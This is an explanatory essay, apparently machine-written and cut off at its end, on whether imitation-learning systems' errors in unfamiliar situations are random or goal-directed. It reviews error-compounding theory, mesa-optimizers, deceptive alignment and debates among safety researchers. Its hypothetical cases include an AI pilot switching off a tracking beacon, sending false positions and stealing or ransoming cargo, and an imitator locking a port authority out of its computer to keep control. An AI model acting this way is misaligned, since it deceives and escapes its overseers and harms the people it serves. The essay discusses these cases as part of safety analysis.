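# Whether an imitator's errors in unfamiliar situations are random noise or systematic goal pursuit

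## What an imitator is, how it leaves its data, and what "coherent" can mean

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an imitator, learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The recordings come from a demonstrator, usually a person, who might be driving a car, guiding a robot arm or writing a web page. The method dates from the late 1980s, when researchers used it to steer experimental vehicles. It is now also the first stage of training for large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

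An imitator tends to do well in situations where it has plenty of recordings. Eventually it meets a situation unlike anything in them, called an off-distribution situation, and makes mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether those mistakes are unrelated slips or serve some goal. If they are unrelated, a powerful imitator is dangerous in the same way as any powerful machine that malfunctions, but if they serve a goal, it could carry out a long series of harmful steps that nobody asked for.

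In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. They read most of the six as describing a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour for its own ends. They find every version of this scenario implausible, though several of the people they answer disagree.

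### Learning by copying

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. An engineer records the situations a demonstrator faced and the action taken in each, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. The model usually gives a probability to every available action, and each training step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the demonstrator's action more probable. Training reduces the loss, which measures how improbable the model made the recorded actions, averaged over the recorded situations. The loss does not measure the consequences of the model's own actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the system acts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward.

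Language models start out as imitators of this kind. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) lists words in a sentence, chess moves and lines of a proof as things that imitation learners now predict. To generate text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the lengthened text back into the model. A model trained only by imitation is called a base model.

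*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitating people from predicting them, and argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the ability of the people it copies. A predictor might, because a user can ask it what people would write under conditions that have never existed, and those people may be more capable than anyone on record. This distinction matters more for how much skill a user can get from a model than for its errors, since both kinds of model are trained to match human output and both have to extrapolate in new situations.

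Few of the systems people use now are pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as RL agents, with a penalty that keeps their output close to a purely predictive base model's. Such a system's mistakes could come from imitation, the reward or both, so experiments on these models are only indirect evidence about imitators.

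The behavioural cloning loss is an average over recorded situations, so a model's behaviour in any other situation does not affect it. Two models that behave identically in every recorded situation and in opposite ways everywhere else have the same loss, and nothing in the training data favours either one. Which one an engineer ends up with depends on how the model's architecture and the learning procedure extend patterns beyond the examples. They often do this sensibly, or imitators would be useless, but the loss does not measure whether they do.

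### How mistakes carry an imitator away from its data

Sometimes the world changes and the recordings no longer match it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the example of a robot that recognises a new cup as a cup but hasn't learned how to grip it. Engineers call any mismatch between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift.

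An imitator can also cause a distribution shift by itself, even if the world hasn't changed. For example, a car might learn to drive from recordings of a careful driver, which show the road from the middle of the lane because careful drivers stay there. If the car steers a little too far to the right, its next camera image shows a view that is rare in the recordings, so its next steering command is less reliable, and the image after that is stranger still. The recordings contain few examples of getting back to the middle, since the driver seldom had to. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this process as a vicious cycle and credits the roboticist Dean Pomerleau with observing it first, in 1989. The same thing can happen when an imitator generates text, because an odd sentence becomes part of the input for every sentence after it.

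*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the damage from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. Let e be the probability that the imitator errs at a single step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If each mistake made later mistakes no more likely, a run would contain e·T mistakes on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result exactly: if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the imitator's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most e·T².

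At each of the T steps, the imitator has a chance of about e of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where e doesn't measure its reliability, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Since at most T steps remain, the expected number of mistakes is at most about T × e × T, or e·T².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per run, or one every ten runs, while the bound allows 10 per run. Doubling the length of the task raises these figures to 0.2 and 40. The upper bound is somewhat loose at T = 100, where an imitator that gets every step wrong after its first mistake would average about 4.9 wrong steps. But Ross and colleagues point to problems in which an imitator's extra cost does grow with the square of T.

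The mistakes behind that average of 4.9 are concentrated in about one run in ten. Those runs contain about 51 wrong steps each, and the rest contain none. Even a very simple imitator's mistakes can therefore come in long unbroken stretches with a single origin, so it is wrong to picture off-distribution errors as independent coin flips. But the 51 wrong steps need not accomplish anything, since a car stuck in a ditch is counted as making an error every second it stays there.

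How far mistakes multiply depends on whether recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues measure e in the situations the imitator itself reaches. They show that if a single wrong action adds at most u to the total penalty when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, then the imitator's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most u·e·T. When the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear again. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to make the imitator reliable in the situations it reaches. The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the engineer retrains it on the old and new examples. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., with systems that learned by imitation alone, DAgger beat earlier approaches.

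Later theory treats discrete and continuous actions separately. For discrete actions, as in text, the outlook is better than the 2010 bound suggests. Simchowitz and colleagues summarise a 2024 result by Foster and co-authors that longer tasks may not make imitation worse when the learner is trained with the log loss, as text models commonly are. The result depends on a strict measure of error that a learner can satisfy only when actions are discrete. A good imitator can choose exactly the same word as the demonstrator most of the time, but its steering angle will always be slightly off.

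Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much worse result for continuous actions such as steering angles or motor forces, where the error in execution can exceed the error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. (An error that grows by a tenth at each step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.) The result holds even when the physical system is stable, meaning small disturbances die away without intervention. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the demonstrations which one is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, and any policy that imitates well enough on the data destabilises one of them.

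For stable systems, the theorem covers only imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed kind of added noise, and it does not apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two practices already common in robotics avoid the exponential growth in error. In a stable system, it is enough for the imitator to commit to several actions before observing the state again. In an unstable system, the demonstrator's actions need some random noise during recording, so that the data include small departures and their corrections.

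These results have two limits. They compare imitator and demonstrator on runs that start in the same kind of situation and follow the same dynamics, so they cover unfamiliar situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to, but not those that arise because the world has changed. They also measure only the total penalty over a run, which can be the same whether a hundred wrong steps cancel one another or build towards something. People who fear catastrophe are worried about steps that build.

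### Three properties that go by one name

An imitator's errors can be "coherent" in three senses. They are consistent between runs if repeated attempts at the same task go wrong in the same way. They are coherent within a run if the steps of a single attempt work together towards one outcome. Pursuit of a goal is more demanding, because the system must take its steps because they lead to the outcome, and must take different steps to the same end if something blocks the way. A ship's pilot who follows a memorised route shows coherence within a run. If a new sandbank blocks the route and the pilot finds a way round it, that is some evidence of a goal.

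Consistency between runs is the easiest of these to measure. Statisticians split a system's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Average squared error equals bias squared plus variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to AI models and defines error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Error-incoherence ranges from 0 (always the same error) to 1 (no consistent error).

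Hägele and colleagues use the terms differently from textbooks. Statisticians usually retrain a model many times, on different samples of data or from different random starting points, and measure how much the resulting models disagree. Hägele and colleagues instead run one finished model repeatedly on the same task, so their variance comes from the random draw of tokens and, in some tests, from changes in the examples shown in the prompt. This is useful for judging whether a model that has just made a mistake would make the same one next time.

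Hägele and colleagues then interpret bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal" and variance as randomness in behaviour and outcome. A hypothetical case shows how much this interpretation assumes.

Three imitators have learned to pilot cargo ships solely by imitating the logs of human pilots. Each makes ten attempts at the same off-distribution task, a voyage to an island harbour in weather the logs do not cover. All thirty voyages end exactly 30 kilometres from the harbour, so each has a squared-distance error of 900.

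- The repeater ends all ten voyages at the same spot, 30 kilometres east of the harbour. Its logs came from ships with a badly adjusted compass, and in bad weather it falls back on compass headings.
- The drifter turns, stops, reverses and circles without any pattern until its fuel is gone. Its ten end points lie evenly spaced around the island.
- The planner carries out ten orderly voyages to ten different places, also evenly spaced around the island. On one it switches off the ship's tracking beacon, radios false positions to the harbour, meets a buyer and sells the cargo. On another it takes the cargo to a cove and demands a ransom. The other eight are just as well organised, and no two have the same purpose.

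The repeater's average end point is 30 kilometres east of the harbour, so its bias squared is 900 and its variance is 0. For both the drifter and the planner, the ten end points average to the harbour, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 900.

| Imitator | Bias squared | Variance | Share of error from variance | Steps fit together within a run | Pursues a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
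| Repeater | 900 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Drifter | 0 | 900 | 1 | No | No |
| Planner | 0 | 900 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A high share of variance does not rule out directed errors, because the score does not distinguish the drifter from the planner. Only the planner is dangerous in the way that the dispute concerns, and having a different purpose on its next voyage does not make it safer. A low share does not establish directed errors either, because a faulty compass is enough to explain the repeater's perfect consistency.

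The result also depends on what one measures. If all ten of the planner's schemes begin by switching off the tracking beacon, a score based on the beacon's state would show the same error every time, with no variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that bias is meaningful only relative to a target, which is why they rely mostly on tasks with definite right answers, such as multiple-choice questions and software tests.

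The measurement is still useful. A plan that needs a thousand separate sessions to work toward the same goal, with no memory passing between them, requires consistency between runs, so high variance would be reassuring about plans of that kind. It is much less reassuring about a plan that one long run could finish. Hägele and colleagues also expect models to drift rather than plan, because variance tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it, and they see a language model before RL as a system that moves from state to state without optimising anything. Their critics can reply that this last claim is the one in dispute, because a model that predicts people who plan may itself have become a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that searches for actions that serve some objective.

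Some people expect an imitator's errors to be scattered. They hold that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation fails to match the human, and that there are many ways to fail but so few of them form a long and effective plan that one will almost never come about by accident. Training also pushes the imitator to resemble people, and as Cohen and Hutter point out, no human has ever gained total control over humanity.

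Others expect that errors can be directed toward a goal. They argue that because people plan, a good enough predictor of people will contain some process that also plans. In situations the data don't cover, that process could keep working but pursue the wrong goal. It could also match the demonstrator until a deviation would make a difference. In either case, the mistakes would serve a common goal.

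## The case that imitation errors are scattered noise

Cohen and Hutter argue from history that a good imitator of people would not destroy humanity. Where the imitation fails, optimists argue that accidental errors are unlikely to form the long series of useful steps that destroying humanity would require.

### Resemblance to people

Cohen and Hutter define total control over humanity as enough control to leave everyone else defenceless, which no human has ever gained. They add that very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore differ from people in two ways, and an observer could easily tell the difference. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, they conclude that it would very probably not do this.

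Cohen and Hutter also use the argument to set a burden of proof. Training searches for a model whose behaviour nobody can distinguish from a human's, and they regard any such model as safe. In their view, anyone who thinks the search could end in a lethal model must give an account in which every step is plausible. They apply this standard to the six arguments they answer in their article, which *AI Magazine* published in November 2025.

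Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies only to systems that learn by copying. They contrast these imitators with RL agents and other long-term planners, which are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people. They want regulators to restrict the spread of the planners without burdening the imitators. Cohen and colleagues warn that an RL agent can cause very bad situations if its reward departs even rarely from what its designers want. Cohen and Hutter's argument about imitators therefore doesn't cover a chatbot trained first by imitation and then by RL.

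Training pushes an imitator strongly to match common behaviour but only weakly to match rare behaviour. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action. If an imitator puts a probability of 1 in 10,000 on an action that no person would take, and is otherwise perfect, its loss in that situation rises by only about 0.0001. Training provides no such push in situations missing from the recordings. A model that has learned what people are like will often apply that knowledge in new situations too, which supports the argument, but the training target does not guarantee it.

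The historical premise also has a weakness. When Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, a reader who agreed with the conclusion objected that no human has ever been *able* to take control of humanity. History is therefore weak evidence of what people would do if they had that ability, and nobody has data on how a person behaves after suddenly acquiring that much power. The reader guessed that many people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they had the chance, and would have been surprised if the share were below a tenth.

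A perfect imitator copies unusual people too. Suppose one person in a million would let humanity die out if they had total control. An imitator that reproduced the whole range of people would, without making any imitation error, do the same in about one in a million of the runs in which it had such control. The premise about extinction also doesn't cover tyranny. A tyrant needs subjects, so someone who would never accept extinction might still want to rule.

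Another participant in the discussion replied that no single imitator would suddenly have such power. People usually gain power gradually, and a good imitator would too. New inventions tend to spread through an economy, so there would probably be many imitators, each limited by the others and by people. The objector accepted much of this but pointed out that it changes the argument. Imitators would then be safe because they are weak, whatever their motives, and only for as long as they stay weak.

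Relying on many imitators to limit one another also assumes that they would act independently. Unlike human officials, who differ in character, copies of one model all have the same parameters. An input that causes one copy to err may cause the others to err in the same way, and then they would do little to restrain one another. The argument about sequences of accidents has the same weakness.

### Many wrong steps in a row

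Suppose an imitator piloting a cargo ship could steal the cargo only by taking ten particular wrong actions in a row, beginning with switching off the tracking beacon. At each step, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the required action by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of all ten is 10⁻⁴⁰. In a billion voyages, the expected number of thefts would be 10⁻³¹.

This figure is too low for most real plans, because the wrong actions need not be consecutive. If they could fall anywhere in a voyage of 1,000 steps, as long as they came in the right order, there would be about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place them, and the chance would rise to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the order didn't matter either, the chance would be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or one voyage in 16 billion. A catastrophe might also have many possible routes, and each would add to the chance, but it would take about 10³¹ different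 plans of the original kind to bring the total up to one in a billion. The exact figure depends heavily on such details, but independent accidents are still very unlikely to carry out a plan.

Independence is much harder to defend, because every action in a run comes from the same model, and every action after the first responds to a situation that earlier actions helped produce. Suppose a hidden shared cause is present in one run in a million and makes each of the ten wrong actions 90% likely. All ten then occur in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the affected runs. The overall chance is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 350 cases in a billion runs.

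More generally, let p be the chance of each required action without the shared cause, q its chance with the shared cause, s the chance that the shared cause is present, and n the number of steps. Then the chance of the whole plan is

(1 − s) · pⁿ + s · qⁿ.

With the numbers above, the second term is more than 10³³ times as large as the first, because the low probability of an independent accident is a factor ten times in the first term, while the low probability of the shared cause is a factor only once in the second.

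Counting errors would not reveal such a shared cause, because it raises the rate of each wrong action only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.009 in 10,000. A tester would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of encountering the shared cause even once, and those runs would have to include whatever conditions trigger it.

The effect of a shared cause also depends on how it changes the errors. In each row below, the shared cause is present in one run in a million.

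| Effect of the shared cause | Steps in the plan | Chance of the whole plan | Expected cases in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each required action becomes 90% likely | 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 350 |
| Each required action becomes 50% likely | 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| Each required action becomes 90% likely | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.03 |
| Some error becomes 90% likely at each step, spread evenly over 1,000 wrong actions | 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁷ | Practically none |

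The last row supports the optimists' case. An unfamiliar situation can make an imitator unreliable at every step, as when a car drifts out of its lane and never gets back. But if this shared cause of errors only confuses the imitator, the chance that it carries out a ten-step plan is still negligible. Optimists can therefore accept that mistakes come in long unbroken stretches and still hold that these stretches don't advance a plan. To be dangerous, a shared cause must favour the particular wrong actions that serve the plan.

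The row for 100 steps also favours them, since even an imitator with a strong pull towards a goal is unlikely to complete every step of a long plan. But the calculation assumes that a single missed step ends the plan. If the imitator could retry each missed step once, its chance of completing a step would rise from 90% to 99%. It would then complete all 100 steps in about 37% of the affected runs, which brings the total back to about 370 cases in a billion. Noticing a missed step and trying again is much of what pursuing a goal requires.

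The many-steps argument therefore depends on whether an imitator's errors share a cause that pushes them in the same direction. People who fear directed errors suggest possible causes, such as a learned planning process with the wrong goal.

Training would probably remove a shared cause of errors that operated in the recorded situations. If an imitator put 90% of its probability on a wrong action and the other 10% on the right one, its loss at that step would be about 2.3, which is large enough to push the model strongly toward the right action. About a thousand runs in a billion recorded ones would be affected, and training could correct the model on each. It would not correct a shared cause that operated only off-distribution.

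The 2026 experiments by Hägele and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they compare separate attempts at the same task. A co-author acknowledged in a reply to the critical post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the team had not studied the correlation of errors within a single transcript.

### The hot mess theory

Some researchers doubt on general grounds that a capable system would pursue one goal for long. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked with Hägele on the 2026 experiments, proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He calls an agent coherent if its behaviour fits a single consistent goal.

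He was answering a familiar story about AI risk, in which a machine with a slightly wrong goal takes over the world because doing so helps it reach that goal. He thinks the story assumes that a superintelligent machine would be "supercoherent", meaning far more coherent than any human or human institution, and he sees little sign of this. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they sabotage themselves and keep changing what they want. When a large language model misbehaves, it usually does something poorly thought out that depends on small details of the prompt or on the random seed. It is almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of its instructions. He also argues that acting only for one goal is a very strong constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

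To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate in a field related to neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, ranked the entities by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described to them as how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal, and how far it was from "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, gave them the entities in random order, and asked nobody to rank them by both qualities.

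Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those the second group ranked as less coherent. The participants also judged the machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein took this as a sign that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal. He thinks such failures would also be easier to catch, because incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered.

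The survey is weak evidence about imitators because it recorded opinions about systems and did not test their behaviour. The machine-learning models on the list also learned in different ways, and included image classifiers, which do not imitate anyone's conduct, and AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that learned partly by RL. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. He reports that participants largely agreed about intelligence but "differ wildly" about coherence, and so may have understood the question in different ways. He adds that an intelligent creature's plans may look incoherent because an observer does not understand them.

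Readers who discussed his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested other explanations for the pattern. Simple things may look coherent because they are easy to describe. A thermostat seems to pursue one temperature with perfect consistency, but outside the narrow conditions it was built for, it does nothing useful to reach that temperature. One reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree would not pull the lever even when it needed water, yet people might still call an oak more coherent than a rat.

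The choice of organisations may also, by itself, have made intelligence and coherence look opposed. Either quality can make an organisation famous, but one with neither usually stays obscure. A list of well-known organisations therefore leaves out most of those that score low on both, which can create a negative correlation even if the two qualities are unrelated among organisations in general.

A more damaging reply is that powerful agents could still be dangerous even if the survey's result is right. One reader rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas, which reassure themselves that humans are too inconsistent to threaten them. Humans kill amoebas all the time, on purpose and by accident, with soap and bleach. Similarly, the survey's participants ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that bind everyone in the country.

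An agent with inconsistent aims could still seek power steadily, because money, allies and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. Even if its aims changed every week, it could gather more of all three every week.

Sohl-Dickstein anticipates part of this reply. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rose tenfold while the coherent fraction fell from 80% to 40%, effective capability would still rise fivefold. He proposes measuring how the two change together, which his survey could not do. Another reader argued that developers already select for effective capability, because customers have little use for an intelligent system that cannot stick to a task.

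It also matters how long an imitator would have to stay coherent to do harm. The survey asked participants to judge an entity's behaviour as a whole, but a dangerous plan may need only one coherent run. People who abandon every new year's resolution can still plan and carry out a robbery, and an imitator that copied human inconsistency perfectly would copy this ability too. The hot mess theory gives some reason to doubt that an imitator would pursue the same wrong goal for years, but much less reason to doubt that its errors could serve one goal for an afternoon.

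### Optimizers among all possible systems

Hägele and colleagues offer a more abstract reason to expect scattered errors. They call a language model a dynamical system because it moves from state to state, with each new token changing the text so far. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose moves bring it closer to some goal. They write that systems that optimize a fixed loss are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A line on a square has measure zero in the same sense, because a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it, even though the line contains infinitely many points.

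In a blog version of the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. Suppose each dimension is divided into ten intervals, and the system must move towards the goal from every resulting cell. With two dimensions there are 100 cells, and with ten there are ten billion. If each move had an even chance of being right, the 100-cell system would get every move right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The team concludes that AI systems will not act as coherent optimizers without considerable effort, and that making systems larger does not automatically remove the difficulty.

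*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* answers that the same reasoning would rule out nearly everything language models already do. The post quotes this reply from Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that its author asked to refute the argument. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero among dynamical systems. Yet language models write grammatical English, because training searches for systems that do well on its objective rather than picking one at random. A property that is extremely rare among all possible systems may be common among those the search finds.

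This reply defeats the argument from rarity. The count of constraints fails for a related reason. It treats each cell as an independent chance event, but a single short rule, such as "always step downhill", can satisfy ten billion constraints at once. The coin-toss comparison repeats the mistake of multiplying 1 in 10,000 by itself ten times when one cause could produce all ten actions.

Optimists can still object to the comparison with grammar in the case of pure imitators. Nearly every sentence in the training text is more or less grammatical, so the loss rewards grammar almost everywhere. It rewards planning only where planning helps to predict what people wrote, and it never directly rewards reaching a goal in the world, as RL can. According to the same post, AI companies are already putting considerable effort into building systems that solve very hard problems over long periods. That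 effort is a good reason to expect optimizers from companies that use RL, but a weaker one to expect them from imitation alone.

Even so, a catastrophe requires far less than a system that optimizes one fixed loss in every state. An imitator might usually behave like a person but, in a few unfamiliar situations, work steadily towards one bad outcome until the run ended. It would not count as an optimizer in this strict sense, so the rarity of strict optimizers is weak evidence of how often such an imitator would occur.

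## The case that an imitator copies human planning with the wrong goal

An imitator's errors could share a dangerous cause if it learned how to plan from the people it copies but got the goal wrong.

### Two routes to a planner inside an imitator

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Training a neural network is such a search, through settings of the network's parameters. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. The definition depends on how a system produces its outputs, not on how good they are. A chess program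 that compares thousands of continuations is an optimizer, but a printed list of strong opening moves is not, even though a player who follows the list may make the same moves.

In June 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will very probably destroy humanity. In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished two ways an imitator could come to contain an optimizer. First, it may learn to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, some of which search for good plans. Second, it may have an objective of its own and imitate people because doing so serves that objective. The first case resembles an apprentice who learned to plan staircases by copying a master carpenter, and the second resembles a burglar who copies a carpenter's manner to get into a house.

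One participant objected that a model that imitates an optimizer is itself an optimizer, whatever its goal. That is true under the 2019 definition, but a model that only aims to imitate goes wrong by copying imperfectly. A model that imitates as a means to some other goal can copy perfectly until it has the chance to pursue that goal, which is the problem of deceptive alignment.

Christiano thought that the language models of the time strongly appeared to optimize because they imitated. He reasoned that users could get them to optimize much more easily by having them imitate a person who was optimizing than by setting up a situation in which predicting a person required solving a hard problem. He later suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person who reasons about the story step by step would write. If the imitated reasoning gives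 the better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected each method to be better in some respects, because models also absorb knowledge about news stories that people lack.

Christiano made this observation about the models of 2022 and didn't claim that it would hold for every later one. He expected a model to have little use for copying human steps in the limit of perfect prediction. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, and in the June post he gave roughly even odds that imitating human thought would still be economically competitive at the time of that transformation.

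### Krueger's argument

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger set out the worry about copied planning in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short post from January 2019. His argument runs as follows:

1. Human decisions come from a process that involves planning.
2. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should, after training on those decisions, approximate the process behind them.
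3. The approximation will probably not be exact.
4. The imitator may therefore plan for something that people don't want. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals, meaning aims that help with almost any other aim, such as control over resources, and this would make it dangerous.

The second step assumes that planning is a compact explanation of behaviour. Listing a taxi driver's thousand recorded routes would take a long table, but "take the fastest open road to the passenger's destination" accounts for most of them in one line and also covers journeys missing from the table. Similarly, Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that even an AI that imitated records of what he would do if he were trying to be nice would be more likely to end up imitating the physical process behind the records than to absorb a general habit of niceness.

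Krueger adds that his argument applies to any demonstrator, human or not, whose decisions fit a model of planning over a long horizon.

He gives the example of a person who plans over a limited number of time steps and an imitator that infers the same planning process without the limit. For instance, a hypothetical harbour manager adds up the profit that each option will bring over the next three years and chooses the highest total. An imitator trained only to imitate the manager's records could infer that the manager adds up profit but miss the three-year limit, and so count all twenty years left on the harbour's lease.

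In the recorded decisions, the effects of every option end within three years. After the recordings stop, the harbour installs a computer that controls all its gates and berths, which creates an option the manager never had.

| Decision | Option | Profit in years 1, 2 and 3 (millions) | Profit in each later year | Three-year total | Twenty-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Resurface the quay | −2, 4, 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
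| Recorded | Patch the quay | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| New | Use the computer to schedule ships | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| New | Lock the port authority out of the computer | −5, 2, 2 | 2 | −1 | 33 |

The manager and the imitator give the recorded options identical totals, so no amount of training on decisions like these would distinguish them. In the new situation, the manager would schedule ships, but the imitator would lock out the port authority. This error is systematic, because the imitator would make the same choice on every attempt and choose later steps to support it. The extra years also favour options that secure control of a harbour, because control yields benefits for as long as it lasts.

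Krueger mentions a second limit that an imitator could miss. A person's utility, the measure of how much they value an outcome, may have a ceiling. For example, someone may want a comfortable income and care little about money beyond that. Records of a person who never reached the ceiling would not show where it was.

A preference for simple explanations makes a learner more likely to omit the limit. Theorists often model learning as weighing hypotheses, where a hypothesis's starting weight halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose the three-year limit takes four bits to state. The planner without the limit starts with 2⁴, or 16, times the weight of the correct one. Recorded decisions on which the two agree change both weights by the same factor, so even a million of them leave the ratio at 16 to 1.

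### Krueger's own doubts

Krueger lists three reasons why his argument might fail, and says that he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

The demonstrator may have information that the imitator lacks. If the harbour manager often acts on phone calls that aren't recorded in the log, a planner using only the log would predict the manager badly, and training might produce something very different from the manager's planning.

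The approximation may also be good enough. In the harbour, an imitator that counted five years instead of three would give the lockout a total of 3, well below the 9 for scheduling ships. It would prefer the lockout only if it counted at least nine years. Many errors in a copied planner would not change its choices, and others would be relatively harmless.

Finally, engineers could restrict training to models that cannot plan. This would make the imitator much less useful, because much of the human behaviour worth imitating involves planning. In a discussion with Krueger later in 2019, Cohen similarly argued that a good imitation of a human should contain a mesa-optimizer as weak, cautious and lazy as people are, and that something would have gone very wrong if it didn't.

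### Cohen's reply from the data

Cohen had proposed running large numbers of human imitators to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, and Krueger's post came up as an objection. Cohen first thought the worry was that an imitator would learn how people plan before it learned what they want. He doubted that this would be catastrophic, because human-like planning towards roughly human goals doesn't resemble taking over the world. Krueger answered that he meant superhuman planning, since a planner without human limitations is presumably simpler to describe than one with them.

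Cohen then considered this hypothesis in a predictor that weighs hypotheses by the rules of probability. For each possible goal, its hypotheses would include one in which the human is a very powerful planner pursuing that goal. Most such planners would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The human in the records does neither, so the predictor would rule out these hypotheses almost at once. Human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal might keep some weight, but Cohen did not see how dangerously powerful planning could.

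The harbour example shows how quickly such evidence can work. Suppose each planner gives its favourite option a probability of 99% and the alternative 1%, and the records include one decision on which the planners disagree. The manager picks the option that is better over three years, which is the correct planner's favourite. This record multiplies the correct planner's weight relative to the other's by 99, turning a disadvantage of 16 to 1 into an advantage of about 6 to 1. The advantage grows to about 60,000 to 1 after three such records and more than 10¹⁸ to 1 after ten. A few revealing records therefore outweigh a head start from simplicity, but the head start lasts indefinitely if there are no such records.

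Krueger called this a very good argument and said he was still working out how decisive it was. He also doubted that neural networks learn this way. He pictured their training as a series of sudden insights, mixed with memorised exceptions that the insights don't yet cover. A network might discover planning in general first, and the limits and shortcuts of human planning only later. It would then go through a dangerous period of planning without those limits and shortcuts.

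In behavioural cloning, this period would often be harmless. Training does not carry out the model's predictions, so an unrestrained planner could not act before later training corrected it. The danger would be greater if engineers ran a half-trained model, as the DAgger method does between rounds of training, or if the planner could resist correction. The model would never learn limits that the records never show, so for those limits the period would not end.

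### What the whole dataset can rule out

Cohen and Hutter develop the reply in their 2025 article. They restate Krueger's argument as resting on the claim that doing something optimally is often a simpler concept than doing it as a human would. An imitator might notice that some human actions look optimal and then act optimally in similar situations, which could include taking control of humanity to ensure success.

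Their main answer is that a predictor has to account for the entire dataset, and people plainly do not plan optimally in most of it. A model that treated people as ordinary humans in most situations and as perfect planners in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome", so a preference for simpler models counts against it. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this problem, but nobody could assemble one, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

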